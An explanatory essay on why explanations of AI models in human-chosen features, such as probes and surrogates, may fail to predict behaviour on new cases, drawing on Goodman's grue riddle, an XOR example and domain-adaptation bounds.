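# Whether explanations in human-chosen features can predict how an AI model generalises

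## Explaining a model in human-chosen features

People usually explain an AI model in terms they already know. They say that a chatbot is honest, that an image classifier relies on ears, or that a model gave an answer out of concern for safety. These explanations use human-chosen features, which are properties that people picked and named before they looked at how the model works. People want to use these explanations to predict what the model will do next, but the predictions can be wrong even when the explanation fits everything the model has done so far.

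In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, what a self-driving car should do. The car could carry on into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. Both models chose to carry on, and both gave roughly the same reason, that a car should not actively steer into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else. Carrying on would now kill four women and swerving would kill four men, and both models chose to swerve.

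"Avoids active harm", "spares pedestrians" and "spares the women" all fit the first answer. Only "spares the women" also fits the answer to the swapped question, and the support for it is weak. The researchers took a single answer to each question, and a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so chance may account for part of the switch. The two answers also don't settle what either model would do with three men against two women. This is an instance of an old problem in philosophy, that past cases leave the next one open, and Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction is a famous version of it.

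### Networks, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs scores for labels such as "husky" and "wolf". A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or fragment that might come next. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay fixed.

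Training sets a network's weights; nobody writes them by hand. It starts with more or less arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats many times. Developers therefore specify how a model learns and not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

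Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. For example, a company might fine-tune a general language model on ten thousand customer-service conversations. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can change the model's response to any input, whereas an instruction in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Current models go through several rounds of fine-tuning. Mayne and colleagues list the stages for the open Olmo 3 models, which first learn from a large body of general text. The models are then trained on examples of how an assistant answers, then on data about which answers people prefer, and then with rewards for solving tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and coding.

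### Features, probes and surrogates

A feature is a property of an input, or of a model's internal state, that a prediction can depend on. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions a well-known case in which a network may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background rather than by how the animals look. The snow is a feature of the photograph, as are pointed ears or a regularity of texture that nobody has a word for. Usage varies. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for structures in the activations that correspond to a concept people can interpret, while in a table of patient records the features are the columns.

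Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. People gain new concepts over time, such as the concept of a smartphone, which nobody had a century ago. But Barez and colleagues allow that a network may also use reusable units of information that have no natural description in any human language. A list of features that people drew up in advance would leave out any such units.

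A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a named concept from a model's activations. To find out whether a language model registers threats, a researcher could collect a thousand messages that contain a threat and a thousand that do not, run the model on each, and record the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the threats and low for the other messages. If this succeeds, it shows that the activations contain information about threats, but not that the model uses it.

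A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate another model's outputs or internal steps, so that people can understand it. For a network that judges loan applications, an analyst can submit thousands of applications and fit a short decision tree, using income, debt and age, that mostly gives the same verdicts. The widely used LIME and SHAP do this locally, fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input. Fitting a surrogate to outputs requires only querying the model, while a probe needs access to its internals. Both start from features that people have already named. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, first extract features from the activations, and these are named afterwards.

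### Reading the numbers

Researchers should test a probe or surrogate on cases they did not use to fit it. The test is in-distribution if those cases come from the same source as the fitting cases, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. Suppose nearly all the wolves in a collection of photographs stand in snow. A snow detector would pass an in-distribution test on more photographs from that collection, but would fail an out-of-distribution test on wolves in a zoo in July. How far out of distribution a test is depends on what changed, and a good result on new photographs is little evidence of a good result on new animals.

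Fidelity is how often a surrogate's output agrees with that of the model it imitates. It differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. If a network mistakes every dog in snow for a wolf, a surrogate with high fidelity has to make the same mistake. A fidelity figure also needs a baseline, because a surrogate can score highly without explaining anything. If a network rejects 95 per cent of loan applications, a surrogate that rejects all of them reaches 95 per cent fidelity.

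Many probes return a score instead of a verdict, and for scores the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one:

AUROC = (positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher) ÷ (all positive–negative pairs)

Suppose three threatening messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a threatening message with a harmless one. The threatening message scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

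AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases, so it can overstate the detector's usefulness in two ways. It does not show where to set the threshold for raising an alarm, and a threshold that suited the old cases may suit the new ones badly. It also does not account for how rare the positives are. If one message in a hundred contains a threat, a detector that catches 90 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages will be right in only about 15 per cent of its alarms.

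Rank correlation is useful when the prediction is an ordering, such as which prompts will make a model refuse most often. Spearman's version converts the values in each list to ranks and measures how closely the ranks agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no consistent relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If a forecaster ranks four prompts 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. Like AUROC, it depends only on order, so a forecaster can score perfectly even if the predicted amounts are badly wrong.

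### Two questions about generalisation

The word "generalise" covers two questions that are easy to confuse. One is what a network f_θ, with its weights θ fixed, will output on an input x′ unlike those it was trained on. We write this output as f_θ(x′). The car example is of this kind, because the models did not change between the original question and the swapped one.

The other question is what training will change beyond the behaviour it targets. If fine-tuning turns the weights θ into θ′, the question is how f_θ′ will differ from f_θ on inputs that have little to do with the training data. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot to give shorter answers may wonder whether it will also become blunter or less ready to admit doubt. This would be spillover, a change in one trait of a model when training or a prompt targets another.

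Predicting what a fixed model will do on a new input takes different evidence from predicting how planned training will change a model. A forecaster can run a fixed model on the new input. With planned training, the model of interest does not exist yet, so the forecaster has to train a copy or argue from the effects of similar training. An answer to one question also does not carry over to the other. Even if the rule "refuses if the message contains a threat" always correctly predicted whether a chatbot would refuse, it would not help predict whether training the chatbot to refuse less would make it ruder, because training changes the weights, and the same weights affect many behaviours. This matters in practice when developers keep updating a model that is already in use. As Barez and colleagues point out, an evaluation then describes an earlier version of the model than the one people are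 using.

### Words for inputs and words for models

These explanations also use human words in two ways. Some words describe features of inputs, such as "contains a threat" or "concerns a patient over sixty". Others describe traits of the model, such as "is honest", "is cautious" or "flatters its users". A reader can tell whether a message contains a threat just by reading it. A claim that a model is honest covers its behaviour across an open-ended range of situations, so no single answer can settle it.

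The description "refuses messages that contain a threat" gives a prediction for any message once somebody has classified it. Predicting from "is honest" also takes a judgement about what honesty requires in the case at hand. Two people who agree that a model is honest may still disagree about whether it will volunteer the flaw in a user's business plan or only admit it when asked. An experimenter can test a feature of inputs by editing it and watching the output, but testing a trait requires samples of behaviour from many kinds of situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, draw a similar distinction between explaining what drove one specific behaviour and reporting general properties of a model. In the car example, the models' own explanations amounted to a trait, a reluctance to intervene, but the swap pointed to a feature of the input, the sex of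 the people who would die.

### Prediction as the standard of success

For someone who has to rely on it, an explanation succeeds if it predicts the model's behaviour on cases not used to build the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers "no", the explanation has failed to predict its behaviour, even though the answer is correct.

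Karvonen and colleagues give an example from real use, in which Google's model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script with a random-number function and misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. One possible explanation was that the names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", misled the model. If so, neutral names should remove the error. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. If the error had persisted, that would have counted against the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check is useful only if the explanation can fail it. The 30 repetitions also guard against chance, which makes the car example harder to interpret.

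Prediction needs a baseline too, because a small edit often leaves the answer as it was, and an observer who always bets on "same answer as before" may do well with no explanation at all. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the observer predict twice, without the explanation and with it, and report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

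If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.3. A negative value means that the explanation made the observer's predictions less accurate. The observers in that study are other language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the before-and-after task to people as well.

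How well an explanation appears to predict a model's answers depends heavily on which new cases the tester picks. Changing one property at a time misses interactions between properties, and careless edits produce cases that could not occur. If a case is too far from the original, it tests something other than the explanation. Chen and colleagues describe a model that calls a hummingbird heavier than a pea because it compares their weights. Predicting its answer about a pea and a dollar bill requires knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation does not give. A narrow explanation also has fewer chances to fail, as "Muslims do not eat pork" does compared with "humans do not eat meat", because it applies to fewer questions. Chen and colleagues therefore score how varied an explanation's predictions are separately from how often they are correct.

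Researchers also judge explanations by faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Nobody can observe that process directly, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how existing criteria can rank the same explanations differently. Faithfulness is also not enough for prediction. Chen and colleagues note that a complete printout of the weights is perfectly faithful, but no human can predict anything from it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) stresses that many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behaviour, so an explanation can predict well and still misdescribe how the model works. This would not matter for prediction if the two mechanisms agreed on every input, but they are known to agree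 only on the inputs somebody has tried, which is why out-of-distribution tests are so important.

Researchers call an explanation plausible when people find it correct and coherent, but a plausible explanation can still fail to predict the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This explanation is sensible and factually correct, and it implies that pork belly is hard to find there too. But GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.

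## Why fitting past cases does not settle the next one

GPT-4's explanation about pork in Casablanca fitted the answer it came with but failed on the next question. An explanation that fits a thousand answers can fail in the same way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with an example about the colour of emeralds that applies almost unchanged to neural networks.

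### Grue and bleen

Goodman started from David Hume's 1739 argument that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) explains that Goodman thought this problem had no answer and did not need one. People justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by pointing to deductions they already accept. Goodman held that people justify predictions in the same way. The remaining task is to write down the rules that good predictions follow. A natural first rule is that each instance of a generalisation supports it, so every green emerald would count in favour of "all emeralds are green".

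Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show that this rule fails. Its definition uses a future time t, such as the start of 2040. An object is grue if somebody observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. An object is bleen if somebody observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue, because the definition depends only on its colour and whether anyone observed it before t. A green emerald that a miner saw in 2030 is grue even if it stays green for ever.

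Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, all before t, and found them all green. Those emeralds were also all grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same thousand instances. But the first generalisation implies that an emerald first observed after t will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue. If instances were enough to support a generalisation, the same stones would be good evidence for both predictions, which is absurd.

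A bigger collection doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable the data are under one than under the other:

P(all green | data) ÷ P(all grue | data) = [P(data | all green) ÷ P(data | all grue)] × [P(all green) ÷ P(all grue)]

The green and grue hypotheses both imply that every emerald examined before t is green, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many emeralds are examined. Anyone who is far more confident in green than in grue after examining them must therefore have been far more confident in green beforehand.

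This is why Goodman called it a new riddle. Hume doubted that past cases justify any prediction. Goodman asked why people treat "green" as projectible, so that its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones, but don't treat "grue" that way. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, reports that seventy years later no solution is widely accepted. He also points out that scientists meet practical versions of the riddle all the time. If a result contradicts a theory, somebody can ask whether the apparatus was malfunctioning, and a theory with enough such exceptions will fit any data.

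### Looking for a fault in the definition

"Grue" looks like a trick, and the obvious response is to find what is wrong with it and ban every predicate with the same fault. One candidate is that its definition mentions a particular time. Another is that it groups some green things with some blue things under one word.

Both complaints depend on taking "green" and "blue" as the starting vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words could define "green" as "observed before t and grue, or not observed before t and bleen". A green object is grue if somebody observed it before t and bleen if nobody did, so it fits the definition either way. They could define "blue" in the same way, with "grue" and "bleen" swapped. For these people, "green" is the patchwork that mentions a time, and "grue" needs no definition. Because the two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical,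 a rule based only on the form of a definition will ban "grue" in one language and "green" in the other.

Goodman argued that what counts as simple also depends on the language, in answer to the common view that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares this to a programming language that has no built-in multiplication, only a built-in function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. In that language F is a single instruction and ordinary multiplication takes work to write. Scorzato gives a more extreme example, in which a theorist can always define a new symbol Ξ so that all of a theory's hypotheses, however many, amount to Ξ = 0. If simplicity is measured by the number of hypotheses, the theory is then as simple as a theory can be.

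Some replies look beyond the definition. Richard Swinburne, another philosopher, pointed out that a person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but has to know the date to see whether it is grue. He proposed that when the two predicates conflict, people should project the one they can check without knowing the date. Scorzato argues that Ξ fails because nobody can measure it directly the way scientists measure temperature. Goodman appealed to entrenchment, meaning how often people have used a predicate in successful predictions, and others have appealed to natural kinds. These replies all bring in facts about observers, instruments or the world that do not follow from how well a hypothesis fits the cases so far.

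Swinburne's reply is harder to apply to a neural network. A person can't see the date by looking at an emerald, but a network may receive a date, a file format or a camera's noise pattern as part of every input. The features a person can check at a glance are therefore a poor guide to the features the network can respond to.

### A model that classifies by grue

Let C be 1 if an object is green and 0 if it is blue, and let T be 0 if the object is observed before t and 1 otherwise. Suppose a model takes in both and outputs C XOR T ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

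| Object | C | T | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, before t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, before t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, after t | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green, after t | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model outputs 1 for green objects before t and blue objects after t, which are exactly the grue objects. The two vocabularies are also algebraically symmetric. If G stands for grue, then G = C XOR T and C = G XOR T, and the two equations are equally simple.

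Suppose that an analyst has only cases from before t and fits a surrogate that uses colour alone. The rule "output 1 if the object is green" matches the model in all of these cases, so its fidelity is 100 per cent. It also scores 100 per cent on an in-distribution test that holds back some of them. After t its fidelity is 0 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

Besides a date, T can be any property that had the same value in every case the analyst collected, such as the make of the camera or the language of the message. In the car example, all four people in the car were men until the researchers swapped the sexes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game with this structure for language models. The truth in the game is the exclusive-or of the answer the task prescribes and the role of the person asking.

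XOR is also only one of the rules that would fool the analyst. Two binary inputs have four combinations, and the cases before t fix the output for only two of them, so four rules fit those cases perfectly. The first is C itself, and the second is C XOR T. The third outputs 1 only for green objects before t, and the fourth outputs 1 for green objects and for everything after t. If half the later objects are green, the colour surrogate's fidelity on them is 100 per cent under the first rule, 0 per cent under the second, and 50 per cent under the third and fourth. If k binary properties stayed constant while the colour varied, the number of rules that fit is 2^(2^(k+1) − 2), which is 4 when k is 1 and more than four billion billion when k is 5.

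These rules are not necessarily equally likely. Training may heavily favour some of them, and a complete reversal may be rare in real networks. But to establish this, the analyst needs evidence about training that the surrogate's fit does not provide.

An analyst who can run the model can often construct an input with T = 1 today, whereas Goodman's gem collector has to wait to examine a later emerald. If T is the only other property that matters, testing one green and one blue object with T = 1 is enough to pick out the right rule from the four. But the analyst has to know which property to vary. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle to neural networks and discusses features that machine-learning researchers describe as "incomprehensible to humans". Nobody would think to vary such a feature on purpose.

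### Missing information and the wrong form

Suppose next that the analyst has cases from both sides of t, with colour and time independent and each value equally common. Each row of the table then makes up a quarter of the cases. The model outputs 1 in half of the cases, so its output has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4.

Colour explains none of this variance. Half the green objects and half the blue ones get a 1, so learning the colour leaves the best estimate at 1/2. No rule based on C alone can do better.

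Giving the analyst T as well does not help if the surrogate has to be additive (a + bC + cT). Moving an object from before t to after it raises the output by 1 if the object is blue and lowers it by 1 if it is green. An additive rule must use the same number c for both colours, and the best compromise is 0. b is 0 for the same reason, so the fitted rule predicts 1/2 for everything. The non-additive rule C + T − 2CT reproduces the table exactly and so explains all the variance.

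The colour surrogate and the additive surrogate both score zero, for different reasons. The colour surrogate lacks the necessary information, so it needs another feature. The additive surrogate has that information, because it uses both colour and time, but it needs a rule in which the effect of one can depend on the other. Fitting more flexible rules in the first case, or searching for a new concept in the second, would waste effort.

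Suppose a model always gives the same output for the same input. If two cases match on every listed feature but get different outputs, the list is missing information, and no rule that uses only those features can be right about both cases. Two green objects from different sides of t are such a pair for an analyst who records only colour. Failing to find such a pair proves much less, because the analyst may not have collected the cases that would reveal one.

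This gets worse if an analyst builds the list of features by the common method of adding one at a time and keeping each only if it improves the fit. On these data, neither C nor T improves the fit on its own, so the analyst drops both, even though the two together are indispensable.

Statisticians call such a case a pure interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines this as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can account for. It shows that AND and OR, which look like different interactions, are both XOR plus separate contributions from each input. Under the balanced conditions above, an additive rule explains two thirds of the variance of AND and none of the variance of XOR. It also explains two thirds of the variance of the rule that outputs 1 only for green objects before t, so an additive surrogate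 would seem to fit that rule fairly well while missing how the two features combine.

Lengerich and colleagues also warn against judging a feature's importance by its coefficient. In C + T − 2CT, colour and time each have a coefficient of 1, so each seems to have a strong effect of its own. But if they are measured from their averages, as c = C − 1/2 and t′ = T − 1/2, the same rule becomes 1/2 − 2ct′, and the separate effects disappear. According to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), two inputs must be uncorrelated and have a mean of zero for their product term to be purely an interaction.

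How much a feature explains also depends on the mix of cases. If a share p of the cases comes after t, colour explains (1 − 2p)² of the variance, and the surrogate rule "output 1 if green" has a fidelity of 1 − p. When 1 per cent of cases come after t, colour explains 96 per cent of the variance and the rule has 99 per cent fidelity, although it is wrong about every later case. When p reaches 1, colour again explains all the variance, but through the opposite rule. A high average therefore gives little reassurance about a rare kind of case, especially if that kind is about to become common.

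Including T in the list of features also does not help if T never varied. When an analyst fits a + bC + cT + dCT to cases from before t, the rule has the right form and the right features, but T is 0 in every case, so the data do not constrain c or d. Any values the fitting software returns for them come from its defaults.

### How far an explanation in chosen features can go

The difference between missing information and the wrong form holds for any model and any list of features. Write f for the model's output and φ for the values of the human-chosen features. E[f | φ] is the average output among cases that share the same feature values, and Var(f | φ) is how much the output varies among them. The law of total variance then states that

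Var(f) = Var(E[f | φ]) + E[Var(f | φ)]

The term Var(E[f | φ]) measures how much the group averages differ from one another, which an explanation in those features can capture. The term E[Var(f | φ)] is the average variation within groups, which no explanation in those features can capture because the features describe all cases in a group identically.

Suppose a network scores four loan applicants. The two with high incomes get 0.9 and 0.7, and the two with low incomes get 0.3 and 0.1. The total variance is 0.10. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the variance between groups is 0.09, and the variance within each group is 0.01. An explanation that uses only whether income is high or low can therefore account for at most 90 per cent of the variation in these scores.

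A particular surrogate g may fall short of that limit. Its mean squared error splits in a similar way:

E[(f − g(φ))²] = E[Var(f | φ)] + E[(E[f | φ] − g(φ))²]

The last term is the distance between the surrogate and the best rule in the same features, so it measures the error that comes from the surrogate having the wrong form. The terms for the XOR model with balanced cases are as follows.

| Surrogate | Features | Missing information | Wrong form | Total error |
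|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Always 1/2 | C | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Best additive rule | C and T | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C + T − 2CT | C and T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a feature never increases the missing information, and if the model has no randomness, a list of features that describes the entire input reduces it to zero. But such a list is no more an explanation than a printout of the model's weights. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so some of the variation within groups is due to chance, and no description of the input could remove it. An analyst can avoid counting this chance variation by defining f as the probability of an answer rather than the answer the model gave.

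These equations do not solve Goodman's problem, because every average in them is taken over some population of cases. For an analyst who records only colour, the missing information is exactly 0 among cases from before t but 1/4 among all cases. An analyst can estimate the missing information accurately from past cases and still learn nothing about its size in future cases.

### When the cases change

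*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an upper limit on a learned rule's error when the new cases differ from those it was trained on. One example is a spam filter trained on one group of people's email and then used for someone new. The same theorem applies to explanations if a surrogate takes the place of the filter and the model's outputs take the place of the spam labels. The surrogate's error is then one minus its fidelity.

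Let H be the set of surrogates the analyst is willing to consider, and h any one of them. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, the bound is

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the old and new cases differ, based on how often surrogates in H disagree with each other. Each pair of surrogates has one disagreement rate on the old cases and another on the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between these rates for any pair. The joint error λ is the smallest total, error on old cases plus error on new cases, that any single surrogate in H achieves.

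To prove the bound, let h* be the surrogate that achieves λ. On the new cases, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the new cases than on the old ones. On the old cases, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

An analyst can estimate d without running the model on any new case. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to separate old cases from new ones. A classifier that does no better than chance indicates a small divergence. An analyst might use this as a safety check, expecting a surrogate that matches the model on old cases to keep working on new cases that look like them.

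This check fails on the XOR model. Suppose the old cases come from before t, the new ones come from after it, and half of each are green. Surrogates that use only C can follow four rules: always 0, always 1, C, and the reverse of C. The mix of colours is the same in both periods, so any two of these rules disagree equally often in both, and d is 0. C has an error of 0 before t and 1 after it, the reverse of C has 1 and 0, and the two constant rules have 1/2 in each period. Each rule's two errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 100 per cent on the new cases, which is the error C actually makes, and all of it comes from λ.

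If the analyst adds T to the list and allows any rule in C and T, λ falls to 0, because C XOR T is now one of the surrogates and is right on every case. The divergence d rises to its maximum of 2, because C and C XOR T agree on every old case and disagree on every new one. The bound is still 100 per cent, so adding T has not made the prediction any safer. But the bound is now high because of d, which the analyst can estimate without the model's outputs on new cases, rather than λ, which the analyst could not. If the analyst allowed only additive scores with a cut-off, λ would fall only to 1/2, since no such rule gets more than three of the four rows right.

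*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) observes that most methods for making old and new data look alike ignore λ, because it depends on the true labels for the new cases. Ben-David and colleagues describe the difference between the old and new labelling rules as one "which we expect to be small". That expectation is reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree about what spam is, but much less so when the labels are a network's outputs and people picked the features in advance. The XOR model's output depends on colour and time in the same way throughout, but the rule connecting colour to output reverses, only because the description leaves out time.

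The choice of features can even make new cases look the same as old ones when they differ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with numbers on a line. The old cases lie between −1 and 0, and the new ones between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for numbers between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 for the others, so a single rule is right about both groups. If the old cases are moved up by 1 and the new cases down by 1, both groups fill the stretch from 0 to 1 and can't be told apart. But the upper half is labelled 1 in the old group, and the lower half is labelled 1 in the new group. The correct labels are now opposite at each point, so the better a rule does on the old cases, the worse it does on the new ones. Describing each input by a short list of human-chosen features can hide the difference between groups in the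 same way. In the extreme case, every input looks the same on the list, so the measured difference between the groups is 0, but the list is useless for predicting labels.

Recording the decisive feature does not remove the danger either if the rules under consideration are too coarse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place old and new cases alternately along a line, labelling every old case 0 and every new one 1. A point's position determines its label, and the same labelling rule applies to old and new cases, but a rule with a single cut-off cannot reproduce these alternating labels. As the points become denser, the divergence for such rules shrinks towards 0 while λ approaches 1. The paper proves that without labels for some new cases, no learning method can guarantee success from similar-looking inputs and an unchanged labelling rule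 alone.

Labelling new cases for a spam filter takes human effort, because somebody has to read each email. Labels are often easier to get when testing an explanation of a fixed model, because they are the model's own outputs and the analyst can simply run it. But the analyst still has to choose cases where the candidate explanations predict different outputs. A colour surrogate tested on another million objects from before t will predict every output correctly, and C XOR T would make the same predictions.

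## Choosing features that support prediction

An analyst has to suspect that time matters before testing a colour surrogate on an object from after t. Cases from before t give no reason to suspect this, so the analyst has to choose features on some other basis. Philosophers have proposed several in trying to explain why people should project "green" and not "grue" (green if observed before t, otherwise blue). Most of these proposals also work as advice on choosing features.

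### A record of past use

Goodman's answer was that people should prefer the better entrenched predicate, the one with the longer record of use in predictions. This record is a tiebreaker between hypotheses that each have some known instances, no known counterexamples and some unexamined cases. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions, but people should prefer the first because they have used "green" in far more predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, points out that Goodman counted uses of a class of things rather than of a word, so a prediction that uses a synonym for "green" adds to the same record.

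Following this advice, a bank analyst would start with income, debt and age rather than the number of vowels in an applicant's name. The advice is conservative because it favours concepts that have been used in past predictions. The word "radioactive" had no such record when Marie and Pierre Curie introduced it in 1898. Goodman let new predicates inherit some entrenchment from related older ones, but that doesn't help much with a concept unlike any before it.

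Many philosophers object that a predicate's history of use is an accident and can't show that the predicate deserves trust. Goodman thought people could ask only for rules that match the predictions they accept. He also argued that rival answers tacitly depend on past use. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that green is special because a painter needs only one pigment to show it at any date, while grue takes two. Goodman replied that a painter could show grue with a single pattern of cross-hatching. Anyone who rejects this as a strange way to paint is appealing to how people usually paint.

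Dorst raises a deeper problem. To know that "green" has the longer record, people have to know which things earlier speakers applied the word to. But everything that anyone correctly called green before t was also grue, so the record fits both classes equally well. Dorst compares this to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's writing about rules. Suppose somebody has only added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. Those sums don't settle whether this person, to go on as before, should say that 68 plus 57 is 125 or 5. Dorst leaves open whether to accept such a sweeping conclusion, since people plainly do learn languages. But the argument shows that entrenchment can rank predicates only for someone who already assumes what people meant by them.

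### Similarity, nature and mechanisms

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Willard Van Orman Quine argued that no animal could learn from experience unless some things already seemed more alike to it than others. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Natural selection favours animals whose sense of similarity leads to good predictions, so people have some reason to trust theirs. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine adds that this sense changes as a person matures and that science eventually moves to standards of similarity based on its theories. For example, whales look like fish, but biologists group them with cows.

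A follower of Quine would start with resemblances that people notice immediately, and replace them when a well-tested theory offered better ones. Goodman rejected the appeal to evolution, pointing out that green and grue have been equally useful so far, so natural selection has had no chance to prefer one. A defender of Quine can reply that an eye that responded to grue would also need a clock, which makes it less likely to evolve. But this reply depends on how eyes work, because past colour predictions would have succeeded equally with green or grue.

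David Lewis, another American philosopher, tried to describe what a good sense of similarity would have to match. He held that a few properties, such as mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural, and that things which share them really do resemble each other. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of those few. Green needs a long definition, and grue needs a longer one that combines the definitions of green and blue with a date. On this view, Goodman's symmetry between the two vocabularies disappears, because definitions have to start from the perfectly natural properties, whatever language people speak.

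Lewis's account gives a standard for features but no practical way to check them against it. Nobody can write out a definition of "wolf" or "threat" in terms of mass and charge, so we can't compare the lengths of such definitions to choose between rival features.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes natural kinds as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests, and says people use them to justify scientific inference. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is good evidence that other pieces do, because all copper shares the structure that makes it conduct. But in an example of Goodman's, finding that a few men in a room are third sons is hardly any evidence that the others are, since nothing comparable connects their birth order.

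Richard Boyd extended this idea to kinds that have no single defining structure. Many biological species are like this, because their members share many traits but almost any one trait can be missing. Boyd called such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, a family of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. In a species, common ancestry and interbreeding keep the traits together. Exceptions and borderline cases are normal, and a prediction about a new member is as reliable as the mechanism.

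Boyd's account suggests that people choosing features ask what makes the properties behind a label go together. This matters because one label can cover different things. Jewellers, for example, use "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in their chemistry. A chemist who had tested only jadeite would make wrong predictions about nephrite, even though both are called jade.

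The account doesn't cover every natural kind. The philosopher P. D. Magnus points out that electrons are a natural kind, although no mechanism holds their properties together. It can also be hard to decide whether there is one mechanism or several. Neuroscientists can treat human memory as a single system or divide it into many, depending on how much detail their purpose requires.

### Convex regions and short descriptions

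Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric test for natural properties in 1990. He represents each object as a point in a space whose axes are qualities such as hue, brightness and size. A property is natural if the points that have it form a convex region, which means that any point between two of them also has the property. For example, if two shades are green, so is every shade between them.

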